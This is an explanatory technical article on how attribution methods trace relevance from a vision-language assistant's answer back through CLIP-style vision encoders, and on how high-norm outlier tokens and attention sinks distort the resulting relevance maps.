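# Artifacts in pixel-level relevance maps traced back through CLIP-style vision encoders

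## From an answer token back to the pixels

A vision-language assistant is a program that answers written questions about an image. Its vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. Its language model takes those vectors and the question, and generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open assistant that uses the vision encoder from CLIP. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021).

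Attribution methods try to show which parts of an image a model's answer depends on. They take one number that the model computed, usually the score of one answer token, and divide it among the parts of the input. Each part's share is its relevance, and the shares displayed over the image form a relevance map. If the answer is "dog", we hope the map highlights the dog. It may well do so, but also show a few bright squares in an empty sky, a faint grid, and speckle across the whole image. Some of what the map shows may be evidence that the model used, and some is introduced by the way relevance is traced back from the answer to the pixels.

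### The forward path

LLaVA-1.5, the successor of LLaVA, uses the encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024). "ViT" stands for vision transformer, "L" for large, and 14 is the side length of a patch in pixels. Radford and colleagues trained this model for one extra round at the higher resolution of 336 pixels.

LLaVA first crops the image to a square and resizes it, as *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes. The encoder then cuts the square into patches. Since 336/14 = 24, there are 24 × 24 = 576 of them, and each holds 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values, or 588 numbers. The first layer, the patch embedding, multiplies these 588 numbers by a matrix that is the same for every patch. The result is a vector, the patch token. Nothing in that multiplication depends on where the patch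 lies, so the encoder adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs from one grid cell to the next:

$$z_i = E\,p_i + e_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the patch, $E$ is the matrix and $e_i$ is the position embedding. The encoder adds a CLS token to the 576 patch tokens. This token doesn't represent a patch, and training makes it a summary of the whole image.

All 577 tokens now pass through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each part computes an update and adds it to the token rather than overwriting it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Before each part, a step called LayerNorm brings the token to a standard mean and spread. CLIP has an additional LayerNorm right after the position embeddings, one of the few changes Radford and colleagues made to the original vision transformer.

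Attention moves information between tokens. Every token produces a query, a key and a value, and the block computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = A\,V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values and $d$ is their length. Row $i$ of $A$ contains positive weights that sum to one, and the update for token $i$ is the average of all values under those weights. A block does this several times in parallel, in so-called heads. The MLP then works on each token separately. After a few blocks the token at the grid cell of the dog's ear is no longer a description of that square. It has collected material from all over the image.

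A small network, the projector, converts the patch tokens into the format of the language model. It was a single matrix in the first LLaVA and has two layers in LLaVA-1.5. Some assistants add further steps, such as resamplers, pooling or the tiling of large images. The 576 visual tokens and the question's tokens then enter the language model, another stack of transformer blocks. The model outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which is the token's raw score before conversion to a probability. Attribution starts from the logit $s$ of one answer token, so a ten-token answer has ten such logits and can have ten different maps.

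### The backward path

How far back a map goes depends on the method. One family follows the attention weights. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the score with respect to it, discard the negative products and average over the heads:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

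The matrix $R$ starts as the identity, so every token depends only on itself, and each layer adds its contribution. At the end, each row of $R$ lists how much every token contributed to one token. The row to read is that of the CLS token for a classifier, and that of the token from which the model makes its prediction for a model that takes image and text tokens as one sequence.

This gives one value per patch, a token-level map. The method cannot go further down because it follows attention, and the patch embedding contains none. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) arranges the values in the patch grid and enlarges them to image size by bilinear interpolation. In the running example, 576 values cover 112,896 pixels. The interpolation produces the smooth blobs in the resulting picture, which cannot show a sharp edge inside a patch.

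Gradient × input does reach the pixels. For each input value $x_k$ it computes

$$R_k = x_k\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_k}$$

and adds up the three colour channels of a pixel. The derivative passes through the patch embedding as it does through any other layer, so the outcome is a pixel-level map with a value for each pixel. Suppose a layer computes $2a + 3b + 1$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. The output is 9. Gradient × input assigns 2 to $a$ and 6 to $b$, which makes 8, and the missing 1 belongs to the constant. For weighted sums like this one the method is hard to fault. A transformer is far from a weighted sum, though, and its gradients are unstable. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, add a more basic reservation: gradient methods explain the derivative of the logit, that is, what a slight change to the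 input would do, and leave the logit itself unexplained.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sets out to explain the logit itself. It starts with the whole of $s$ at the output and hands it down one layer at a time, and in each layer every input gets a share in proportion to what it contributed in the forward pass. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$, weights $w_{ji}$ and outputs $z_j$ the basic rule is

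$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero. If 18 units of relevance arrive at the toy layer above, $a$ gets 4, $b$ gets 12 and the constant keeps 2. LRP too can run all the way to the pixels; its inventors designed it for single pixels of image classifiers in the first place, as *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) recounts.

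The property that LRP aims for is conservation: relevance sums to the same total at every layer,

$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)} = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} = \dots = s$$

so that the map decomposes the score, and a pixel with a relevance of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 of the logit. In practice the books balance only if one counts the constants. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), whose *AttnLRP* adapts LRP to attention, regard the relevance that a constant absorbs as kept within the network. Arras and colleagues put it more strictly: the inputs' relevance equals the logit only when all constants in the model are zero, which makes a handy test of an implementation.

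For an assistant the full account is longer, and it helps to write it out:

$$s = R_{\text{pixels}} + R_{\text{text}} + R_{\text{position}} + R_{\text{CLS}} + R_{\text{constants}}$$

Part of the logit is attributed to the words of the question and to the answer tokens already written. Of the part that enters the encoder, some is attributed to the position embeddings and some to the learned starting vector of the CLS token, neither of which corresponds to any pixels. The map shows only the share attributed to pixels, which may be small. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, traced answer logits back with AttnLRP and found that text tokens received most of the relevance.

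Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided. This matters in attention, which multiplies two computed quantities, the weights and the values. For a product $a \cdot b$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, gradient × input gives 6 to each factor, 12 in all, which is twice the actual output. AttnLRP halves these amounts and gives each factor 3. An older LRP rule treats the attention weight as a constant and gives all 6 to the value. Both LRP rules conserve relevance here, but AttnLRP passes some of it to the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights, while the older rule passes it only through the values.

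A plausible picture also doesn't show that a map conserves relevance. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a straightforward extension of AttnLRP to five vision transformers, built differently from CLIP's, made relevance vanish deep inside the network or grow several times over. The maps still pointed at the right objects. Common localisation tests measure little beyond the position of the brightest pixel, which a map has even if its relevance sums to zero.

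Many attributions for assistants stop at the input to the language model and don't continue back through the vision encoder. Allouche and Keshet run LRP through the language model only. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, likewise score the image tokens of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, two recent open assistants. In one of their examples, the answer depends on an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranks the cap 164th among 176 image tokens, but it rises to 2nd when the method adds up all the indirect paths through the model's written reasoning. The choice of path inside the language model can therefore determine whether the evidence shows up at all. But even a perfect ranking of image tokens can't show which pixels mattered, because the token at the cap's position already has information from other patches mixed in. Only tracing back through the encoder can show how much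 of that token's content came from the cap.

### Where the relevance enters the encoder

Much of what people know about relevance maps for CLIP comes from a different score, the similarity between an image and a caption. To compute it, CLIP takes only the CLS token from the output of the last block, applies a linear projection and compares the result with the caption's vector. All relevance traced back from this score therefore enters the encoder through the CLS token. At the output of the last block, the derivative of the score with respect to each of the 576 patch tokens is exactly zero, as Chefer and colleagues noted in 2020 for classifiers of the same design. The patches first receive relevance inside that block, where the CLS token attends to them.

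LLaVA's projector takes CLIP's patch tokens as input, so relevance traced back from an answer enters the vision encoder at all 576 of them, in different amounts, rather than at the CLS token. It also enters at an earlier layer, before CLIP's last block. Liu and colleagues compared patch tokens from before and after that block on ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science questions, and got 90.92% accuracy with the earlier ones and 89.96% with the later ones. The difference is less than one point on a single benchmark, and their explanation, that the last layer leans towards global and abstract properties of the image, is a hypothesis. This explanation fits CLIP's training, which rewarded only the CLS token. *GalLoP* (2024) gives that training as the reason why patch tokens are of low quality after the last block and why earlier studies preferred those from the block before.

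If a LLaVA-type model takes its tokens from before the encoder's last block, that block has no effect on the answer, and attribution software that starts from the encoder's final output explains a computation the assistant never used. An attribution method also has to combine the attention rows of 576 tokens, weighted by the relevance each received from the language model, instead of reading off a single row. The CLS token can still receive relevance even where the projector drops it, because patch tokens attended to it in earlier blocks. A distortion measured on CLIP similarity maps may be weaker, stronger or absent in the maps of an assistant with the same encoder.

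With newer assistants, one has to check the model's code to see whether the encoder has a CLS token. Allouche and Keshet tested LLaVA-1.5, three Qwen models and MiniCPM-o 4.5, and they list LLaVA-1.5 and all the Qwen models as using CLIP, but that label is too coarse to establish whether a particular release has the token. Methods that read the CLS row can't be used on an encoder without one, and Nishankar and colleagues list several vision transformers, including Swin and PVT, on which such methods fail for similar reasons. Gradient × input and LRP can start from whichever tokens the projector takes.

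### What counts as an artifact

An artifact is a pattern in a relevance map that comes from the architecture or the attribution rule rather than from image content that supported the answer. In medicine, the word can also mean a flaw in the scan itself. Nishankar and colleagues use it this way when they mention the clinician who must know whether a model found a lesion or relied on a scan artifact. If the model did base its diagnosis on a flaw in the scan, a map that highlights the flaw is correct because the flaw supported the answer, even if the diagnosis is bad. Relevance in a surprising place therefore doesn't prove that the map contains an artifact.

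Sometimes a relevance map is wrong because it reflects the order of the network's calculations rather than anything in the image. Suppose a network computes $a \cdot b \cdot c$ with the values 2, 3 and 4, so that the output is 24, and relevance is split equally between the two factors of each multiplication. If the network multiplies $a$ and $b$ first, $c$ receives 12 and the others receive 6 each. If it multiplies $b$ and $c$ first, $a$ receives the 12. Both orders compute the same function, but they produce different maps. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) raises this objection against AttnLRP.

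Relevance on background tokens is harder to interpret. In many vision transformers, a few patch tokens, often over sky or a blank wall, develop abnormally long vectors, and the model appears to use them to store information about the whole image. If the language model draws on such a token, high relevance correctly describes the computation, since altering the token may change the answer. But when the map is overlaid on the image, the same value implies that this particular patch of sky mattered, which is false if another patch would have served equally well. Whether the relevance is an artifact therefore depends on whether the map is meant to describe tokens or pixels. One can test the token by altering its vector while leaving the image alone, and test the pixels by altering them and running the encoder again. If the logit changes in the first test but not in the second, this suggests that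 the model uses the token but that the pixels beneath it contributed little.

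## Patch tokens with abnormally large norms

The norm of a token is the length of its vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Some patch tokens over plain background have abnormally large norms, and the literature calls them high-norm tokens or outliers. They receive a lot of attention from other tokens, so any method that traces relevance through the attention layers is likely to encounter them.

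A token with a large norm tends to keep it, because LayerNorm rescales only the copy that enters a block, not the residual stream itself. Once the norm reaches several hundred, an ordinary update hardly changes the token's norm or direction.

### Discovery in DINOv2

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found these tokens through a failure of LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch features. LOST worked well with DINO, an encoder that learns from images alone, but poorly with its otherwise stronger successor, DINOv2. The attention maps of DINOv2 contained isolated peaks in the background, which DINO's maps lacked. Encoders that learn from class labels (DeiT-III) or captions (OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP) also had the peaks, so DINO was the exception.

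Darcet and colleagues then measured token norms in ViT-g, the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers. At the output, most norms are between 0 and 100, while a small, separate group of tokens has roughly ten times the usual norm. They chose a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37% of the tokens exceeded it. At that rate, an image of 576 patches, as in the LLaVA example, would have about 14 such tokens, though CLIP's rate may differ.

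In ViT-g, the norms of the outlier tokens separate from those of the other tokens around layer 15. The outliers appear only after about a third of training. Among six DINOv2 model sizes, from Tiny to giant, only the three largest had outliers.

The patches under high-norm tokens carry little information of their own. Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the patch embedding, before attention had mixed information between patches, and found that those that later became outliers were very similar to their neighbours. Outliers are also more common near the image border, where photographs usually show background. At some grid positions, more than 20% of the tokens were outliers. These positions also formed vertical stripes, which Darcet and colleagues traced to a separate source of artifacts, the way DINOv2 resized its position embeddings during training.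 *SinkPruner* (2026) describes the same pattern in the vision encoder of a multimodal model, where spikes in the CLS token's attention fall on high-norm tokens, mostly in repetitive regions. Its evidence consists of example images.

### What the tokens contain

To find out what a token contains, one can train a linear probe, a single matrix that predicts some property from the token's vector. If the probe predicts the property accurately, the vector encodes it in an easily readable form.

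Two of the probes by Darcet and colleagues tested for local information. The first predicted which grid cell a token came from, and was right for 41.7% of normal tokens and 22.8% of high-norm ones. The average distance from the true position was 0.79 for normal tokens and 5.09 for high-norm ones. The second reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.4 for normal tokens and 25.2 for high-norm ones. The gap is notable because high-norm tokens tend to come from plain patches, such as sky, which ought to be easier to reconstruct than detailed ones.

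To test for global information, a classifier was trained to identify what the whole image shows from one random token, either normal or high-norm. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 17.1% with a normal token, 79.1% with a high-norm token and 87.3% with the CLS token. On car models, a normal token gave 10.8% and a high-norm token 85.2%. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, the standard benchmark with a thousand everyday classes, where a normal token gave 65.8% and a high-norm token 69.0%, both well below the CLS token's 86.0%. A single high-norm token over empty sky can therefore identify an aircraft elsewhere in the image, but its advantage over a normal token varies widely between datasets.

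Darcet and colleagues drew their storage hypothesis from this. It holds that large models, after enough training, identify redundant patches and use the corresponding tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. When they trained models with a few extra register tokens, the outliers disappeared from the patch tokens. This fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit any account in which the network only needs a place for a few vectors with large norms. A probe shows that the information can be recovered from a token, but not whether the later layers read it.

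### How a few neurons produce them

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). They ran 1,000 ImageNet images through the encoder and recorded the largest patch norm after each attention sublayer and each MLP. The norm jumps after the layer 6 MLP. Right afterwards, the CLS token starts attending strongly to individual patches, which suggests that the large norms cause the attention peaks rather than the reverse.

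An MLP can lengthen a token very directly. For a token $x_i$ it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x_i) = \sum_n a_n(x_i)\,w_n + b$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, a scalar that depends on the token, and $w_n$ is a learned vector that is the same for every token. A neuron with a huge activation therefore adds a long vector in the same direction in every image. In layer 6, fewer than ten neurons had consistently large activations on outlier patches. Their activation maps matched the norm maps almost perfectly, covering all the outliers in an image, not only the one with the largest norm.

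Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons and find them with a short algorithm. For each image, it lists the set $O_j$ of positions where the token's norm exceeds a threshold, which was 75 for OpenCLIP. It then averages each neuron's activation over those positions and over all $M$ images:

$$\bar a_n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_j|}\sum_{p\in O_j} a_n(I_j,p)$$

The search covers the layers up to layer 5, just before the outliers appear, and selects the ten neurons with the highest average activation. This ranking alone shows only a correlation, and a neuron that is highly active on every patch would also be selected.

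The causal evidence comes from an intervention on register neurons. For each neuron, the authors took its highest activation anywhere in the image, wrote that value in at a patch of their choice, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then acquired the outlier's high norm and the CLS token's attention, and the other patches lost both. The authors could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. The intervention didn't work with randomly chosen neurons, even when they were given the register neurons' large activations, so the direction $w_n$ matters as well as the size of the activation. The $w_n$ of register neurons have unusually large entries in a few particular dimensions, which random neurons lack.

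The network depends on whatever the outlier tokens do, so removing them altogether lowers its accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (classification by comparing the image with the class names, without further training) fell from 71.3% to 55.6%.

The same procedure worked on DINOv2 ViT-L, where the outliers appear at the MLP of layer 17 and fewer than 25 neurons have disproportionately high activations on them. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, an assistant with a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, the authors selected 100 register neurons out of roughly 100,000. These results don't explain how the early layers identify redundant patches. The authors acknowledge that they studied only neurons, and that attention layers and position encodings may also contribute.

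### Hiding written text under an outlier

Moving outliers onto chosen patches tests more directly whether those patches lose their content. CLIP is prone to typographic attacks. If someone writes "piano" on a mug, CLIP may classify the mug as a piano. Jiang and colleagues took about 1,000 such images from the RTA-100 dataset and used text recognition to locate the largest piece of writing in each. This time using OpenAI's original CLIP, they then moved the outliers onto the patches that contained the writing.

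Moving the outliers onto the writing reduced the attack success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%. Jiang and colleagues also tried painting over the writing with the region's average colour, which reduced the rate to 7.6%. The two methods work equally well, although painting changes about 10% of the input and moving the outliers changes about 0.02% of the neurons. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the information in the patch is lost and doesn't move elsewhere. This seems right for these images, because if attention had already copied the word into other tokens during the first few layers, moving the outliers should have worked less well than painting.

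The test, however, examines outliers in places where they don't normally occur. Natural outliers occur on patches that look like their neighbours, so the model loses little information by overwriting them. The test gives a reason to distrust a bright square at an outlier's position in a relevance map, since the pixels there probably had little influence after the first few layers.

### Which models have them

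Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the work of Darcet and colleagues on more models. They confirmed most of it for DINOv2's giant model, but several claims did not hold across the other models.

Small CLIP encoders can also have high-norm tokens. DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B, both with fewer than 300 million parameters, have them, and OpenCLIP-B has at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. DINOv2-B has none. Darcet and colleagues had already seen outliers in the base sizes of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, so the model-size threshold for these tokens was a finding about the DINOv2 family.

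Baxevanakis and colleagues also repeated the probes. Instead of using a fixed cutoff, they treated the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers. DINOv2-S has no real outliers, but this definition still labels some of its tokens as outliers, which makes it a useful control. Each cell of the table gives the result for normal tokens first and high-norm tokens second.

| Model and source | Position accuracy (%) | Pixel reconstruction error | ImageNet accuracy from one token (%) |
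|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-g, Darcet and colleagues | 41.7 / 22.8 | 18.4 / 25.2 | 65.8 / 69.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g, Baxevanakis and colleagues | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B, Baxevanakis and colleagues | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M, Baxevanakis and colleagues | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S (no real outliers), Baxevanakis and colleagues | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |

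The reconstruction errors of the two groups are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a row. For OpenCLIP-B, the model here most similar to an assistant's encoder, two of the three probes gave the expected results. The position probe gave a mixed result. Its accuracy is slightly higher for high-norm tokens than for normal ones, but its average distance from the true position is also larger (6.38 against 3.87), and always guessing the centre would give only 5.35. Outliers may occur more often in certain grid cells, which would let a probe score well by predicting those cells. In DINOv2-S, the tokens with the highest norms also contain less local information than the rest, but they are hardly any better for classification. A gain in global information therefore seems to be a more specific sign of a real outlier than a loss of local information.

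The control also weakens a recent claim that outliers hold texture. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) broke down the tokens of DINOv2-small at layer 8 into simpler features and found mostly texture and background in the 2.37% with the largest norms. This model doesn't appear to have real outliers, so the result may only describe the ordinary tokens with the largest norms.

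The last correction concerns Darcet and colleagues' use of "artifact" and "high-norm token" as synonyms. This works for ViT-g because its attention and norm maps look almost the same. In DINOv2-L, however, Baxevanakis and colleagues found strong attention peaks over patches with unremarkable norms, and they conclude that a high-attention token needn't have a high norm.

That may depend on where the norms are measured. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured them at the output of the last block. Jiang and colleagues report that in the same model the largest patch norm drops in the last block, so they looked for outliers one layer earlier. The last block computes its attention map from the tokens that enter it, before the drop. Some of the peaks without high norms could therefore belong to tokens whose norms were high when the attention was computed and fell afterwards. *Taming Outlier Tokens in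 Diffusion Transformers* (2026) shows a similar pattern in SigLIP2-B, a CLIP-style encoder, where the outliers are strongest in the penultimate layer and somewhat weaker in the final output. If an assistant takes its patch tokens from before the last block, as LLaVA does, checking only the encoder's final output could miss outliers that the language model receives.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also found high-norm tokens in Swin and PVT, which differ from the standard vision transformer by processing the image in stages of decreasing resolution. In PVT-b2, the high-norm tokens were worse than normal ones for classification, the reverse of the pattern in CLIP and DINOv2.

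### Rival accounts of the cause

The storage hypothesis explains why outliers appear on redundant patches and why a classifier can classify the whole image from them, but not why storage should need such long vectors. In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) doubt that these vectors store anything. In 500 ImageNet images, the outliers of DINOv2 ViT-g had an average norm of 434.0, against 57.6 for normal tokens, and pointed in nearly the same direction. Within an image, the average angle was 3.1 degrees between two outliers and 72.8 degrees over all pairs of patch tokens. Between outliers from different images, it was 5.5 degrees.

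Wang and colleagues explain the direction by the network's weights. If one multiplies a vector by the same matrix over and over, it turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most, wherever it started, and it grows if the stretching factor exceeds one. A transformer isn't a matrix, so they approximate each layer $i$ by a matrix $E_i$. They pretend that there is only one token, which reduces attention to a linear map, ignore the rescaling in LayerNorm, and fit the MLP by least squares. The product

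$$G_i = E_i E_{i-1}\cdots E_0$$

then stands for the whole network up to layer $i$. The direction in which $G_i$ stretches its inputs most (its leading left singular vector) lies very close to the measured outlier direction after layer 20. It depends on the weights only and not on any image. When the authors limited how strongly the weight matrices can stretch, the outliers became fewer and shorter.

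This account predicts the direction well, but it can't explain why only 2% of the tokens become outliers, because a network with only one token has no competition between patches. The sudden jump at a single MLP also looks different from steady amplification, although a few neurons with a shared output direction might well produce such a singular vector.

The small angle between these tokens still leaves plenty of room for information about the image. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by a vector of length 42, which is not much less than the length of a normal token. The 79.1% result on aircraft indicates that the tokens do carry such information.

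A different explanation starts from the fact that a token's attention weights always sum to one, so it can't attend to nothing. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose that transformers get around this with a few tokens that attract the attention and return nearly the same value whatever the input is, acting as a constant, or bias, in the attention layer. In CLIP ViT-L, fewer than four enormous entries account for the effect. They first appear at layer 13, and their values stay largely the same across images. Setting the two largest to zero significantly reduced zero-shot accuracy, but setting them to their average over many images hardly changed it.

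The results of Jiang and colleagues support this for CLIP. After zeroing the register neurons, they gave each attention head a constant extra key and value, averaged over 1,000 images. Accuracy recovered fully, from 55.6% to 71.3%, without any outliers. A constant can't contain information about the current image, so zero-shot classification evidently doesn't need whatever global information the outliers hold. Consistent with this, Darcet and colleagues observed that in OpenCLIP the outliers are clearly visible in the keys and queries but not in the values, as if the matrix that computes the values filtered them out, in which case the tokens would attract attention but pass on little.

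If outliers only substitute for a missing constant, a network trained with such a constant should not develop any. Sun and colleagues found none in a small GPT-2 language model trained this way. *DINOv3* (2025) tried the same approach in a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters, but some high-norm patches remained, and register tokens dealt with them better. The bias account therefore explains most of what CLIP's outliers do for the network, but perhaps not every cause of outliers across models.

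*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) argues that attention goes to the background because of the training signal. A label or caption describes the whole image without indicating where the object is. Since attention connects all patches and most patches are background, the network can spread information about the object into the background and summarise the image from there. Shi and colleagues call this lazy aggregation and regard high norms as a late symptom of it. To measure it, they check whether the patch token most similar to the CLS token lies inside the box around the object. It did in 39.8% of images for OpenCLIP's vision transformer, against 53.9% for a convolutional network with CLIP training. With registers the high norms disappeared, but the figure was 37.6%. When Shi and colleagues changed the training so that the CLS token collects information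 only from selected patches, the high norms also disappeared and the figure rose to 50.1%. An encoder without high-norm tokens can therefore still keep much of its information about the object in the background.

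## How high-norm tokens distort relevance maps, and what registers change

A high-norm token can produce a bright square over empty sky in several ways. Its large norm can inflate a product such as gradient × input. The attention it draws can inflate any map built from attention weights. The token also collects information from other patches, so a map can correctly mark it as relevant but wrongly attribute that relevance to the sky at its position. Correcting one of these effects often leaves the others unchanged.

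### Length at the encoder's output

In the first LLaVA, the projector multiplies each raw patch token by a matrix, so a long token tends to stay long on its way into the language model. Gradient × input then assigns to token $i$

$$R_i = z_i\cdot g_i = \lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert\cos\theta_i$$

where $z_i$ is the token, $g_i$ is the derivative of the answer's logit with respect to it, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two. If two tokens have equally long gradients at the same angle, their relevance is proportional to their norms.

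Suppose that 12 of the 576 patch tokens are ten times as long as the others and that all gradients are equal. The 564 ordinary tokens get one unit of relevance each, and the 12 long ones get ten units each, or 120 in total. The long tokens then have 120/684 = 17.5% of the relevance, although they make up only 2.1% of the patches. The distortion looks even worse on screen because display software usually scales a map to its maximum, which draws every other patch at a tenth of full brightness. The dog is then barely visible, even though more than 80% of the relevance lies on ordinary patches. Clipping the colour scale at the 97th percentile would make the dog visible again, but the long tokens would still have 17.5% of the relevance.

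The assumption of equal gradients may well exaggerate the effect. The language model normalises tokens before it processes them, which can make the gradient at a long token smaller. If it were ten times smaller, the two effects would cancel and the share would return to 2.1%. But token length still affects the language model. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) multiplied the projected image tokens by 0.01 before they reached the language model. Its early layers then changed these tokens more, and its visual understanding got worse. For a particular assistant, plotting $\lVert g_i\rVert$ against $\lVert z_i\rVert$ would show how much of the inflation remains.

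LRP doesn't have this direct dependence on length. The projector handles each token separately, so LRP passes all the relevance arriving at a token back to that same token, regardless of its length. A bright square in an LRP map at this point must come from the language model.

### Attention inside the blocks

Inside the encoder, LayerNorm rescales the copy of the token that enters each block, so the length itself no longer matters there. What matters is the token's direction, which gives it a key that attracts attention from nearly everywhere. The update of token $i$ is $o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, a weighted average of the values $v_j$. If $g_i$ now denotes the derivative of the score with respect to this update, then

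$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i\cdot v_j, \qquad A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,(g_i\cdot v_j)$$

A map of raw attention shows only $A_{ij}$. The product on the right also depends on what the attended token passes on. Suppose a token gives 50% of its attention to a patch of sky with $g_i\cdot v_j = 0.1$ and 5% to the dog with $g_i\cdot v_j = 1$. The sky is ten times as bright as the dog in the attention map, but both contribute 0.05 to the score. The rule of Chefer, Gur and Wolf multiplies attention by its derivative, so the two would be equally bright in its map.

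So the distortion depends on whether high-norm tokens have large values. The measurements of keys, queries and values suggested that in OpenCLIP they don't. Jiang and colleagues found more support for this when they computed maps from each of the three, since the value maps already had fairly clean backgrounds. A map of the CLS token's raw attention in such an encoder will therefore exaggerate the outliers more than a map that takes the values into account. AttnLRP falls between the two because it also sends relevance to the keys, which are what make these tokens unusual.

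In the residual stream, LRP divides each entry's relevance between the old token and the block's update in proportion to their sizes. If an entry is 200 and the update adds 2, the old token keeps 99% of the relevance. An outlier token in CLIP has a high norm because a few of its entries are enormous, so relevance that reaches those entries stays at the same grid cell through each block, back to the MLP that created them. Relevance in the token's ordinary entries can move to other patches much more easily.

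### Information gathered from other patches

An accurate relevance value can still mislead when it appears over the wrong pixels. Suppose a token over the sky receives 30% of the relevance for the answer "aircraft", and 80% of the relevant content in that token came from the patches showing the aircraft. A token-level map at the encoder's output places the whole 30% on the sky. If the relevance is instead traced back to the input and divided among its sources in proportion to their contributions, 24% returns to the aircraft and 6% remains on the sky. These numbers are invented, but probes of DINOv2 did find tokens of this kind.

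Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to expect the same in CLIP in *To Sink or Not to Sink*. First, in the second-to-last layer, an ordinary token gets attention mainly from its neighbours, while a high-norm token gets it from all over the foreground or the background, depending on the attention head. This is weak evidence because it shows which tokens use the high-norm token, not where its content came from. In a second, more direct test, they passed the image tokens through the language model with attention to them switched off, so that the tokens couldn't exchange information there, and recorded the words the model predicted from each. In 300 images of cats and 300 of people, high-norm tokens were strongly associated with the main object, and other tokens much less so.

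Tracing relevance back to the input can return only part of it to the patches it came from. The relevance assigned to the outlier token's very large entries mostly stays at that token's position, for the reason given above. Some of it arguably belongs to the sky patch, because the patch's plainness helped determine where the outlier formed, but a viewer who sees the sky highlighted for "aircraft" is unlikely to interpret the map that way.

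### Sinks from the encoder and sinks from the language model

For an assistant, this matters only if the language model uses the high-norm tokens it receives. Studies disagree about whether it does, partly because an assistant can have two kinds of attention sink. An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention whatever the query. Encoder sinks are high-norm tokens that the vision encoder produces, while language-model sinks are image tokens that become sinks only inside the language model.

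Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, describe the language-model sinks of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Attention maps for the words "knife" and "cup" had bright patches in the same irrelevant places. The tokens there had huge values in entries 1415 and 2533 of the hidden state, as did the marker that begins every text, a well-known sink in language models. To detect them, the authors divide the larger of these two entries by the root mean square of the whole vector:

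$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}x_k^2}}$$

A token counts as a sink if $\phi\ge 20$. Blocking attention from the text to these image tokens hardly changed the model's benchmark results, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a significant drop. Most of the sinks lie in the background, as encoder sinks do, so the two are easy to confuse by eye.

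Jiang and colleagues argue that encoder sinks also disturb the language model. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, they averaged the attention from the answer token to the image tokens over all layers and heads. The resulting maps have bright spots at the encoder's outliers, and the spots disappear when the outliers are moved out of the image. Because this intervention changed only the encoder, it is better evidence than the matching positions alone. But they show the effect only in pictures of selected examples and give no numbers.

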